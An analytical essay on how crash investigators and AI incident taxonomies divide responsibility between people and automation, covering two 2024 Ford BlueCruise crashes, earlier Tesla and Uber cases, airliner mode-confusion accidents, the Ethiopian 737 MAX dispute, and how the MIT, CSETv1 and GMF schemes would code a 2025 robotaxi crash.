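At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was going about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit, with BlueCruise on and the driver's hands off the wheel. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver some distance ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda late and changed lanes quickly to avoid it.

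The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all". The NTSB found no sign that he was drunk or tired. He had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and seemed to understand how BlueCruise worked.

The car's monitor warned the driver whenever he looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, and it gave warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so the monitor classed him as attentive and gave no warning, although he spent four of those five seconds looking at the screen. (Elsewhere in its report the NTSB gives his total time looking forward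 as 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists add up to one second.) Counting the time before each warning, the NTSB estimated that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the screen exceeded two seconds, the longest that NHTSA's design guidelines recommend for a single glance. The danger came from the repeated glances. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) requires driver monitors in its top-rated cars to add up short glances. Ten seconds looking away from the road within any 30 counts as distraction, and the driver must look ahead for two seconds to reset the count. The San Antonio driver's total was well over ten seconds. He might still have avoided a warning if he had looked up for two seconds, but the car did not record enough data to show whether he did.

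The module that should have stored what the car's sensors detected saved nothing about the crash. Investigators established that automatic emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it, but they could not tell whether any sensor had detected the Honda. They also could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes that a driver is impaired.

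### Philadelphia

In Philadelphia eight days later, the driver was facing forward. She had received one warning, 26 seconds before the crash, but at the end the monitor rated her attentive, even though its camera image showed an object in her hand. Investigators wanted to know whether a driver could look at a phone held in that position without triggering a warning.

They put another driver in the same model of car, matched his posture to the image and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The monitor classed him as looking at the road whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone there, the monitor correctly classed him as looking away. The phone had presumably raised his gaze just enough to cause the error.

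The test showed that the driver could have used a phone without the monitor detecting it, but not that she did. The NTSB never obtained her phone, and the police could not download its data. Phone records show only that she was not calling or texting at the time of the crash. The NTSB therefore described phone use as "likely". It was more certain about alcohol, and estimated that her blood alcohol level at the time was between 0.14 and 0.19, compared with Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08.

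Ford's cruise control had a feature that could have limited her speed, though BlueCruise worked without it. The feature reads speed-limit signs and holds the car to the limit plus a margin of up to 20 mph that the driver chooses. Even when on, it could have allowed 65 mph in the 45 mph work zone, but no more. Nothing in the car records whether the feature is on, but investigators inferred that it was off because the car was doing 71 to 72 mph.

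The Ford's speed gave the driver less time to see the stopped cars. With a clear road ahead, the first of them would have come into view 524 feet away, about five seconds before impact at 71 mph or eight seconds at 45. But another car ahead of the Ford, which swerved round the stopped cars at the last moment, may have hidden them until then. The Ford stored only two seconds of sensor data from before the crash, so the NTSB could not determine when the driver could first have seen them.

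This gap matters more than the NTSB's conclusion suggests. The NTSB found that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to respond, but it analysed an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit. At 72 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 400 feet to stop, so an attentive driver with the full 524 feet could have stopped. If the other car hid the hazard until three seconds before impact, the same driver would have hit it at about 42 mph unless they also swerved. In that case, attention alone might not have prevented the crash, and speed would be a but-for cause along with inattention.

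Emergency braking did not help. The sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of zero, and the car needs a confidence of five to brake. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to use. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to recognise a stationary car at high speed at night. The owner's manual listed the system's range as extending to the car's top speed, but warned that it performed less well in the dark.

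The car had done well in safety tests, but the tests of emergency braking for a stopped vehicle only went up to 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe. A new federal standard, due to apply to most new cars from September 2029, will require cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least to start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car that started braking from 74 mph at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit at about 39 mph. In one study it cites, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash is 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

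### Seven statements

The two Ford crashes are the latest in a series. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018. That March, Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee supervising it was looking at a phone. Prosecutors later charged the employee. Five days after the Tempe crash, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into a barrier in Mountain View, California, while its driver was apparently playing a phone game. In March 2019, a Tesla hit a lorry crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida, much as one had in Williston.

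The table paraphrases the NTSB's statements and keeps its order.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors | Is design, a regulator or an employer named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | The lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot's design, as a contributor to the overreliance | Design |
| Culver City, 2018 | The driver's lack of response, due to inattention and overreliance; Autopilot's design; the driver's use of it against the maker's guidance | None | Design, within the probable cause |
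| Tempe, 2018 | The test operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because of a phone | Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency; the pedestrian's crossing; Arizona's weak oversight of testing | Employer and state regulator |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot's steering, due to its limitations, and the driver's lack of response, due to distraction and overreliance | Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring; for the severity of the injuries, a damaged barrier that state agencies had not reported or repaired | Design and state highway agencies |
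| Delray Beach, 2019 | The lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot's design; Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use it; NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking for such limits | Design and federal regulator |
| San Antonio, 2024 | The driver's failure to respond, due to distraction stemming from overreliance and disengagement | The system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car; that car's position | Design, as a limit on detection |
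| Philadelphia, 2024 | The driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol and to distraction stemming from overreliance and misuse | The driver's speeding; Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise | Design, as a limit on speed control |

The probable cause includes the person supervising the system in all seven crashes. It includes an employer only in Tempe, where the supervisor was at work, and the federal regulator only in Delray Beach.

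### Why Mountain View begins with the steering

In the other six crashes, the automated system stayed in its lane and failed to slow for what was in the way. In Mountain View, it steered the car out of its lane and towards the barrier. Investigators could hardly describe that crash without starting with the steering, since the driver's error was failing to correct it.

The difference between acting and omitting to act is probably not the whole explanation. A Level 2 system is supposed to keep the car in its lane, while the driver is responsible for recognising every obstacle. In Williston, the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path. By that standard, the system's lack of response in Williston was normal, but its steering in Mountain View was abnormal. This is the ranking by normality that Halpern describes. It depends on accepting the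 manufacturer's account of what the system is for, which buyers who expect a car to stop for a lorry might not do.

The order of events may also have played a part in the wording of the Brown and Mountain View statements, but it does not explain the Ford ones. The lorry turned before Brown failed to react, and the Tesla in Mountain View steered before its driver failed to correct it. Both times the NTSB put the earlier event first. In San Antonio, the Honda had stopped before the Ford's driver failed to respond to it, but the NTSB put the stopped Honda last.

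### Does the order track causal weight?

People tend to read the first item in a probable cause statement as the main cause. Good Morning America reported that the "primary" probable cause in Williston was the lorry driver's failure to yield together with Brown's overreliance. The NTSB's statement does not use the word "primary" or weight the causes. Fortune (2017) reported that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash, whereas the NTSB had said that it contributed to Brown's overreliance.

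The Williston findings make it hard to read the order of the causes as a ranking by weight. Investigators concluded that either driver had enough sight distance to have prevented the crash. Both failures therefore pass the but-for test and have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, so listing the lorry driver first cannot mean that his failure was more necessary than Brown's. The lorry driver did have the legal duty to give way, and the police cited him for failing to do so.

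A comparison of Williston with Delray Beach also counts against the idea. The crashes were physically very similar, but the NTSB described Autopilot's design as contributing to the driver's overreliance in the first and to the crash itself in the second, where it also cited NHTSA. After Williston, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify that they had done so. In its Delray Beach statement, it cited Tesla and NHTSA for failing to do almost exactly those things. The design's causal contribution had hardly changed, but by 2019 the NTSB had told manufacturers and NHTSA what to do about it. The change in wording therefore resembles a finding of breach of duty more than a change in causal weight.

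In both Ford crashes, the same model of car, running the same software, failed to brake for a stationary vehicle. The NTSB found that both situations were probably beyond what the car's collision-avoidance systems could handle, yet only the San Antonio statement lists the failure. The NTSB may have thought that alcohol and speed were enough to explain the Philadelphia crash. But someone comparing the two statements could wrongly conclude that the braking system performed better there.

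The best argument that the wording is linked to causal weight rests on the division between probable cause and contributing factors, not on the order within each. In San Antonio, a driver who had been watching for those 12 seconds would almost certainly have avoided the Honda, while better emergency braking might only have reduced the speed of the collision. That fits ICAO's distinction between causes and contributing factors. Similarly, the NTSB found that at 45 mph in Philadelphia, the car's systems would have been "more likely" to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. Culver City does not fit this pattern, because the NTSB included Autopilot's design in the probable cause there.

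The NTSB does not apply the ranks consistently enough to support fine comparisons. In a press release, the NTSB (2026) said overreliance "contributed" to both Ford crashes, but its formal statements of the same day included overreliance in the probable cause.

The statements also leave out much of what investigators found. Ineffective driver monitoring was a contributing factor in Mountain View. In the Ford crashes, the NTSB documented two flaws in the driver monitor and told Ford to fix them, yet neither statement mentions monitoring. The NTSB also found that the lack of federal guidance on Level 2 systems had led to "safety-critical design gaps", and it criticised NHTSA for missing a deadline to require technology that detects drunk drivers. The Philadelphia statement includes neither point. It could have included the lack of guidance, but not the missed deadline, which fell in November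 2024, eight months after the crash.

### Overreliance as a cause

The NTSB has named overreliance in every statement on a crash involving a Level 2 system. It starts with drivers' failure to respond to hazards that an attentive person had time to avoid, then looks for signs that the automation was the reason. In San Antonio, these were the repeated warnings, the driver's long looks at the screen and his or her familiarity with BlueCruise. In Williston, they were the long stretches without hands on the wheel and the use of Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not intended it.

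Naming overreliance also points to a different remedy. The obvious response to plain distraction is to tell drivers to pay attention, but the NTSB thinks such warnings have had limited effect. When drivers are distracted because the car seems to be handling the driving, its makers can change how it behaves. All six new recommendations in the report on the Ford crashes went to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA or Ford.

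The objection to the word "overreliance" is that it still presents an effect of the system's design as the driver's personal failing. The NTSB itself accepts that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation and prone to complacency. If most people will eventually stop watching a system that seems to work, then the lapse is a foreseeable result of selling such a system. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, came close to this view in a statement attached to the Williston report. He called the crash an example of what can happen when companies introduce automation "because we can", without enough thought for the human element, but he agreed with the probable cause.

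The objection is strong, but it doesn't show that drivers have no part in the failure. Homendy knows that lane-centring would distract her and leaves it off. The NTSB also distinguishes drivers whose minds wander from those who deliberately misuse the system, for example by playing a game. A lapse that the manufacturer could have predicted can be a breach of duty by the driver and also evidence of a breach by the manufacturer.

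The evidence for overreliance is also weaker in some cases than the wording of the probable cause suggests. In Williston, investigators could not determine why the driver was inattentive, yet the probable cause attributes his inattention to overreliance. Perhaps they meant that they knew why he felt able to stop watching, but not what he was doing instead. In Philadelphia, the NTSB could not interview the driver or establish how well she knew BlueCruise, though it later stated that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor. A driver with that much alcohol in her blood might have missed the stopped cars even without automation. The NTSB was more careful in its analysis than in its probable cause statement, attributing her disengagement only "at least partially" to overreliance.

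Citing overreliance also risks circularity. If the main sign of overreliance is that a driver failed to respond, overreliance cannot explain the failure. San Antonio is the most convincing case because the record of where the driver was looking is independent of the outcome.

The Williston wording best connects the driver's conduct to the car's design. It cites the driver's overreliance and then the design that permitted him to disengage for so long. The Ford statements cite overreliance without explaining what permitted it, and they mention the design only in the car's failure to detect the Honda or to limit its speed. The San Antonio statement could have traced the overreliance to a monitor that accepted a glance of a fifth of a second as attention to the road.

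## Mode confusion in aviation accidents

Pilots can experience mode confusion when they misunderstand what the automation does in its active mode. This can lead to a crash even when the automation works exactly as designed.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods at Ohio State University did much of the early research on mode confusion. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) starts from the older idea of mode error, in which someone carries out an intention in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine on which the same action has different effects in different modes. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* therefore classes it as a breakdown between person and machine.

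Sarter and Woods thought the older idea of mode error was too narrow for cockpits. A simple word processor changes mode only when the user does something, but an aircraft's automation can change modes by itself, so a pilot can make a mistake by failing to act. Sarter and Woods therefore write about "mode awareness", the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

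Mode confusion differs from a malfunction, in which the machine fails to work as designed, and from a slip, in which a person knows the right action but does another, such as pressing the wrong one of two similar buttons. It also differs from a loss of manual skill, since a pilot who has lost that skill may know exactly what the aircraft is doing and still fly it badly. An accident can involve more than one of these problems. For example, a slip can put the automation into a mode that nobody expects.

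### How modes change

An airliner's autopilot moves the surfaces that bank the aircraft and raise or lower its nose. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers, which set engine power. Pilots choose modes for both on a panel in front of them, and abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active.

Speed depends on both engine power and the angle of the nose, so the automation can control it with either. In one kind of descent, the autopilot holds a chosen slope while the autothrottle adjusts power to hold the speed. In another, the engines idle and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the aircraft descends as steeply as that requires. A pilot who expects the first kind and gets the second may soon be much too low.

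Some mode changes need no direct command. The automation may switch modes when the aircraft reaches an altitude the pilot entered earlier, or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. A pilot's action can also change the mode as a side effect. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to the crash of an Airbus at Bangalore, India, in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one previously selected. At that stage of the descent, this also put the aircraft into a mode in which the engines idled. The pilot probably did not expect a mode change and so did not look for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

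Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulator mission that tested their understanding of the automation. During an aborted take-off, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they failed to disconnect it. Only four pilots managed the automation correctly, and one of them was just following the standard procedure. A few of those who got it wrong could explain the modes afterwards but had not used what they knew, a problem the researchers call inert knowledge. The sample was small and the researchers chose difficult situations, so these are not error rates for ordinary flights. But when most trained pilots misunderstand the same system in the same situation, an investigator has good reason to examine the system as well as the pilot who crashed.

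### 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg, France, in darkness and cloud. The crew had planned an approach they knew well, but it would have meant a delay, so they switched to one they rarely flew. The controller's radar guidance left them to one side of the approach track. They then had to turn, prepare the aircraft for landing and start descending at the same time. They began the descent at the right place but at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800, and hit a mountain roughly a minute later. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

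According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, the pilots' recorded conversation suggests that they meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320's panel, pilots set both the angle and the rate of descent with the same knob and read both in the same window. A separate button, some distance away, selected between them. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", in digits three times the size of the letters that identified the mode. A pilot who forgot the button could therefore set what looked like the right number and start the descent with the same knob.

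The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) calls both a mistake of this kind and the simple error of setting the wrong number "quite probable". The investigators proved neither. They could not rule out a fault in the button or in the transmission of the number to the autopilot, but thought it very improbable.

The main flight display showed the active mode, and a box appeared around it for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot could read the mode only by looking almost directly at it. The target rate or angle did not appear on that display, although the targets for heading, altitude and speed did. Pilots learned to make a selection on the panel and check it on the main display, but they could not check the rate or angle there.

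Other instruments showed that the aircraft was descending four times too fast, with its nose unusually low and its speed rising. The captain noticed the speed and used the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, apparently without asking why the aircraft was accelerating. The commission thought this probably showed almost total confidence that the autopilot was doing what the pilots had asked. Both men were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and their recorded conversation was all about their sideways position and preparations for landing.

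### Go-around at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. He triggered a small lever below the thrust lever knob that selects go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) treats this as unintentional. Pilots move their fingers in the same direction to trigger the lever as they do to reduce power.

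The commission could reconstruct most of the next 100 seconds from the flight data and the voice recording.

| Seconds after the lever | What the crew did | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggers the go lever | Adds power and displays "GO AROUND" |
| 5–7 | The captain points out the mistake and says "Disengage it" | Stays in go-around mode |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots; the first officer keeps pushing the nose down | The autopilots adopt go-around mode and start tilting the tailplane to raise the nose |
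| 25 and 40 | The captain warns that the aircraft is still in go-around mode | The tailplane tilts to its nose-up limit |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots | The tailplane stays at its limit |
| 52 | The crew continue the approach | A protection against stalling adds power, which pushes the nose up |
| 58–66 | The captain takes control, then decides to climb away and adds full power | The nose rises further, eventually to more than 50 degrees |
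| About 100 | The aircraft has stalled, and it hits the ground | |

The pilot's control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the whole tailplane, which has about three times the area of the elevators. For a while their effects cancelled out, and the aircraft flew almost normally while the tailplane moved towards its limit. No warning alerted the crew directly to the conflict. When engine power rose, the elevators could no longer hold the nose down. Seven of the 271 people on board survived.

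*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, attributes mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, or failing to predict what comes next. The Air Inter pilots had probably misidentified the mode, but at Nagoya the display was correct and the captain read it correctly. He seems not to have known how to get out of the mode. He apparently tried to select landing mode, but on this aircraft that did not cancel a go-around. A pilot first had to choose another mode for both vertical and sideways guidance.

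It is also unclear why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had cancelled the go-around. He had flown the Boeing 747 and may have believed from that experience that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot.

The manual would not have helped much. One passage described overpowering the autopilot as a protection against a malfunction, and another warned pilots not to push against a working autopilot, but the manual did not explain how to tell which situation they were in. It also did not mention that if a pilot changed only the vertical mode, "GO AROUND" would disappear from the display while part of the go-around function stayed active.

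### An autothrottle on hold

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 with 307 people on board was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying was still training on the 777, and the captain monitoring him was on his first flight as an instructor. The aircraft was too high, so the trainee selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the pilots have set. They had set an altitude above the aircraft, so it began to climb.

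The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains that this made the autothrottle change to HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controls the speed. "HOLD" then appears on the main flight display, as a picture published by Informa Markets shows. Neither captain noticed, nor did a third pilot who was observing.

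In HOLD mode, the autothrottle leaves the thrust levers where they are until the pilot or the automation commands otherwise. A pilot could easily take "hold" to mean that the autothrottle is holding the speed. UPI (2013) reported that the trainee told investigators he believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD.

The automation nearly corrected the mistake. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed and kept the aircraft at 137 knots, the proper approach speed. But the NTSB found that the two were never off together. It also found no mention of the practice in the 777 manuals.

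At 500 feet the speed was briefly correct, but it kept falling because the engines were still idling. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but added power only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

This accident also involved manual skill. In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the NTSB concludes that with more practice flying the 777 by hand, the trainee would most likely have recognised the falling speed and added power. The airline's policy was to use all the automation as fully as possible. Mode confusion explains why the autothrottle was not protecting the aircraft, but it does not fully explain why three pilots failed to act on the airspeed shown on their displays.

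### How the investigators divided the causes

All three investigating bodies found causes on both sides, though they divided them differently. The table groups their main conclusions by subject.

| | Air Inter 148 | China Airlines 140 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Few cross-checks, little communication, attention fixed on sideways navigation | Triggered the lever, engaged the autopilots in the wrong mode, kept pushing; the captain took over late | Mismanaged the descent, switched off speed control by mistake, monitored speed poorly, abandoned the landing late |
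| Training and experience | Two pilots new to the type; little practice in such approaches | Insufficient understanding of the automation | Inadequate training in visual approaches and the automation |
| Documentation | None named | Unclear manual | Inadequate description by Boeing |
| Design | Descent controls that made errors more likely and displays that gave too little warning | Position of the lever, no direct warning of the tailplane conflict, extra power at a bad moment | Complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems |
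| Other organisations | No ground-proximity warning on board and no French rule requiring one; weak state oversight | A modification not yet fitted, which Airbus had not made mandatory and France had been slow to order | None named |
| Ranking | Reasons for the crew's lack of awareness in no order of importance; operating context listed separately | Twelve factors, as "a chain or a combination" | Crew failures as probable cause; the rest as contributing factors |

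The French commission thought the layout of the descent controls increased the probability of certain errors, particularly under a sudden heavy workload, but it could not establish whether the layout alone had caused this crew's error. This finding meets ICAO's definition of a contributing factor but does not establish a but-for cause. The commission still recommended changes, including that the A320 show the target rate or angle on the main display and express it unambiguously in its normal units.

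The case against the design is stronger at Nagoya. Pilots had worked against the autopilot in similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than about 15 kg of force above 400 feet. The Japanese commission concluded that this would have prevented the aircraft's abnormal condition, so its absence passes the but-for test.

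Airbus had classed the modification as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to fit it whenever a flight control computer next needed repair. None needed repair before the crash. The repair centre in Singapore began accepting the work only in December 1993, which left the airline about four months. After the crash, the airline finished the job by 7 September 1994, so it could evidently have moved faster. But the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also faulted Airbus for not explaining clearly why the change mattered, and its twelve factors included the airline's delay, the manufacturer's classification and the French authority's slowness.

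The NTSB attributed the probable cause of the Asiana crash entirely to the crew, as it did to drivers in several of its statements on Level 2 crashes. It listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor, but referred to complexities that Boeing and Asiana had "inadequately described", which leaves it unclear whether the fault lay in the system or in the explanation. The NTSB recommended work on both. It made 27 recommendations in all, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*.

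Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but told the NTSB that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain it. KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Asiana had an obvious reason to share responsibility with Boeing, but its point is a good one, because an autothrottle that kept controlling the speed would have prevented the crash. An alert crew would have prevented it too, so the NTSB probably ranked the crew first because watching the speed was their job.

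Reporters still read blame into such findings, as FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* did with the Japanese conclusions.

### Recording the mode

Investigators could not have explained any of these accidents from a record showing only that the automation was on, like the "engaged" entry in US car-crash reports. They needed to know which mode it was in, and they did not always have a direct record of that.

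Fire destroyed the Air Inter aircraft's flight data tape, but the same data survived on a second recorder that had no crash protection. That recorder held more than 200 kinds of measurement, but not the pilots' selections on the panel or what their displays showed. Investigators had to infer the mode by comparing the flight with simulations and reading the memories of some of the aircraft's computers. They concluded that the aircraft was "almost certainly" in the descent-rate mode, but could not establish how it got into that mode. The commission suggested studying the use of protected video recordings of the cockpit.

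At Nagoya both main recorders survived. Investigators knew to the second when the autopilots came on, but not which pilot had engaged them, because neither mentioned it. When the captain said "Disengage it", he could have meant the go-around mode or the autothrottle, though the commission thought the mode more likely. A control timeline can therefore show exactly when the automation changed state without showing who gave the command or what they meant by it.

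The Asiana pilots survived, so investigators could interview them. Accounts given after a crash are open to doubt, since a pilot may rather admit to a misunderstanding than to inattention. The trainee's account is fairly credible because parts of it reflected badly on him. UPI reported that he admitted he was not very confident in his knowledge of the system and felt he should study more.

Investigators also receive comments from other parties. The French commission sent its draft to Airbus, Air Inter, the pilots' unions and the NTSB's representative, among others. All of them replied, and the commission discussed their responses at three further meetings before agreeing on the final text. France took part in the Japanese investigation as the country of manufacture. Four months after the Nagoya crash, before the Japanese investigation had finished, the NTSB (1994) urged the American regulator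 to have the autopilot logic reviewed, so that a pilot's input would disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode.

### Ethiopian 302

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Unlike in accidents caused by mode confusion, the pilots had not misread a mode. A sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air was giving a false reading. MCAS, a system Boeing had added for certification reasons, responded to that reading as it was programmed to, repeatedly pushing the nose down without any command from the crew.

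*U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings* reports that Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau attributed the crash to these "uncommanded" inputs and criticised the lack of MCAS documentation for flight crews. On this account, the crew faced a dangerous system that they had little chance of understanding.

The NTSB took part because Boeing is an American company. It agreed that MCAS had played a part, but thought the bureau had neglected the crew's handling of the emergency and the airline's failure to prepare its pilots (AVweb, *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*). The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time (quoted in Aviation Week, *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*).

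The NTSB also called the finding on documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash. It objected that the bureau had left out evidence about the sensor, whose vane a bird strike had probably broken off.

The NTSB sent comments on the Ethiopian accident investigation bureau's draft report in March 2022. When the bureau left them out of its final report, the NTSB (2022) took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing them itself. France's accident investigation bureau also criticised the Ethiopian investigation, according to AirlineRatings' *More Omissions In Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*.

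Both countries had interests at stake, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline and Boeing is one of America's largest manufacturers. But their positions on causation are closer than the dispute suggests. The aircraft would not have dived if MCAS had not activated, and if the NTSB is right about the procedures, a better response from the crew would have saved it. The MCAS activation and the crew's response would then both be but-for causes. The two sides disagree mainly about how much anyone could fairly expect of that crew.

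The NTSB has the stronger argument on documentation, because MCAS was publicly known by March 2019. After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed the previous October, regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training. Sarter and Woods found that pilots in a simulator could sometimes explain a system on the ground and still fail to use that knowledge in flight, so a written instruction is weak evidence that a crew was ready.

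The NTSB's earlier work also supports the Ethiopian side. In 2019 the NTSB reported that pilots in the two MAX accidents had not responded to MCAS as Boeing's hazard assessments had assumed, and it raised the problem of several alarms and alerts going off at once. It expressly left it to the countries investigating the crashes to analyze the pilots' actions. If Boeing's safety case depended on a quick and correct response that two crews in succession failed to give, their failure is evidence against the assumption as well as against the pilots. The bureau could have accepted the NTSB's point about the crew and still criticized MCAS, and it made its own account easier to dismiss by leaving the comments out.

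## How AI incident taxonomies code mixed responsibility

Air crash investigators can take hundreds of pages to explain how a crew and an autopilot came to work against each other. The editors of an AI incident database have far less space to explain an event. They classify it using an incident taxonomy, a fixed set of categories that lets people search, count and compare events.

For accidents under shared control, a coder must be able to record that a person and an AI system both caused the harm, the order in which they acted, and who or what had control when the harm happened. One small crash can be used to test every scheme for this. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, its safety monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control and drove it over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. The software failed first, the operator was steering at the end, and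 the crash would not have happened if either had not failed.

### Human, AI or other

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a catalogue of AI risks that researchers gathered from published lists. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by entity ("human", "AI" or "other"), intent ("intentional", "unintentional" or "other") and timing ("pre-deployment", "post-deployment" or "other").

Sidhu and colleagues trace this taxonomy to a 2016 classification of the ways in which AI could become dangerous. The taxonomy's makers designed it to classify risks, but the repository's AI Incident Tracker now also uses it for real incidents. A listed risk tends to have one subject, such as criminals who write scams with AI or a chatbot that gives false medical advice, so choosing one entity is easy. The choice is harder for real incidents because they often have two subjects.

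Most coders would probably enter the fence crash as "human", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", since the operator was steering. A coder who focused on the stuck software could just as reasonably choose "AI" instead of "human". Recording both would require using "other", which also covers causes that are neither human nor AI and descriptions too vague to classify, so a search for "other" would not separate out the cases of shared responsibility.

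The timing field records a stage in the AI system's life, not the order of events. The robotaxi getting stuck and the operator hitting the fence both happened after deployment, so they get the same value. When two causes fall in different stages, the field has room for only one, and a coder would have to leave out the other. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, Ford chose a cruise control that ignores some stationary vehicles at high speed before it sold the car, and the driver's lapse came long afterwards.

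### Two taxonomies in one database

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, including MIT's, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

One taxonomy, CSETv1, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, count 70 criteria in it, covering topics such as the AI system, sector, location and harm. Annotators distinguish tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. They also distinguish harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen.

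Two CSETv1 fields bear on responsibility. In one, annotators judge whether the technology's behaviour is clearly linked to the harm. In the other, they choose the system's level of autonomy: it acts without real-time human oversight, it acts while a person watches and can override it, or it makes suggestions and a person decides.

The damaged fence is a tangible harm. The link to the technology is a "maybe", because the software's failure brought the operator in but the software did not steer the car into the fence. For autonomy, an annotator would probably choose the level at which a person watches and can override, since there was a safety monitor on board. That level fits the journey but not the crash, because the operator was steering by then. No level covers a car that a person is steering, presumably because the levels are meant to describe how a system normally works. SAE International's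 levels have the same limitation, as they assign roles in advance.

The database's other in-house scheme is GMF, short for "goals, methods and failures". A coder enters what the system was for (such as face recognition), the technology behind it (such as a transformer neural network) and the technical cause of its failure (such as distributional bias), and marks each entry as "known" or "potential". These labels are useful because news reports rarely establish why a system failed, and someone counting failures can leave out the guesses. But "potential" describes how certain a cause is, not how much it contributed, so a "potential" failure may turn out to be the main cause of the accident.

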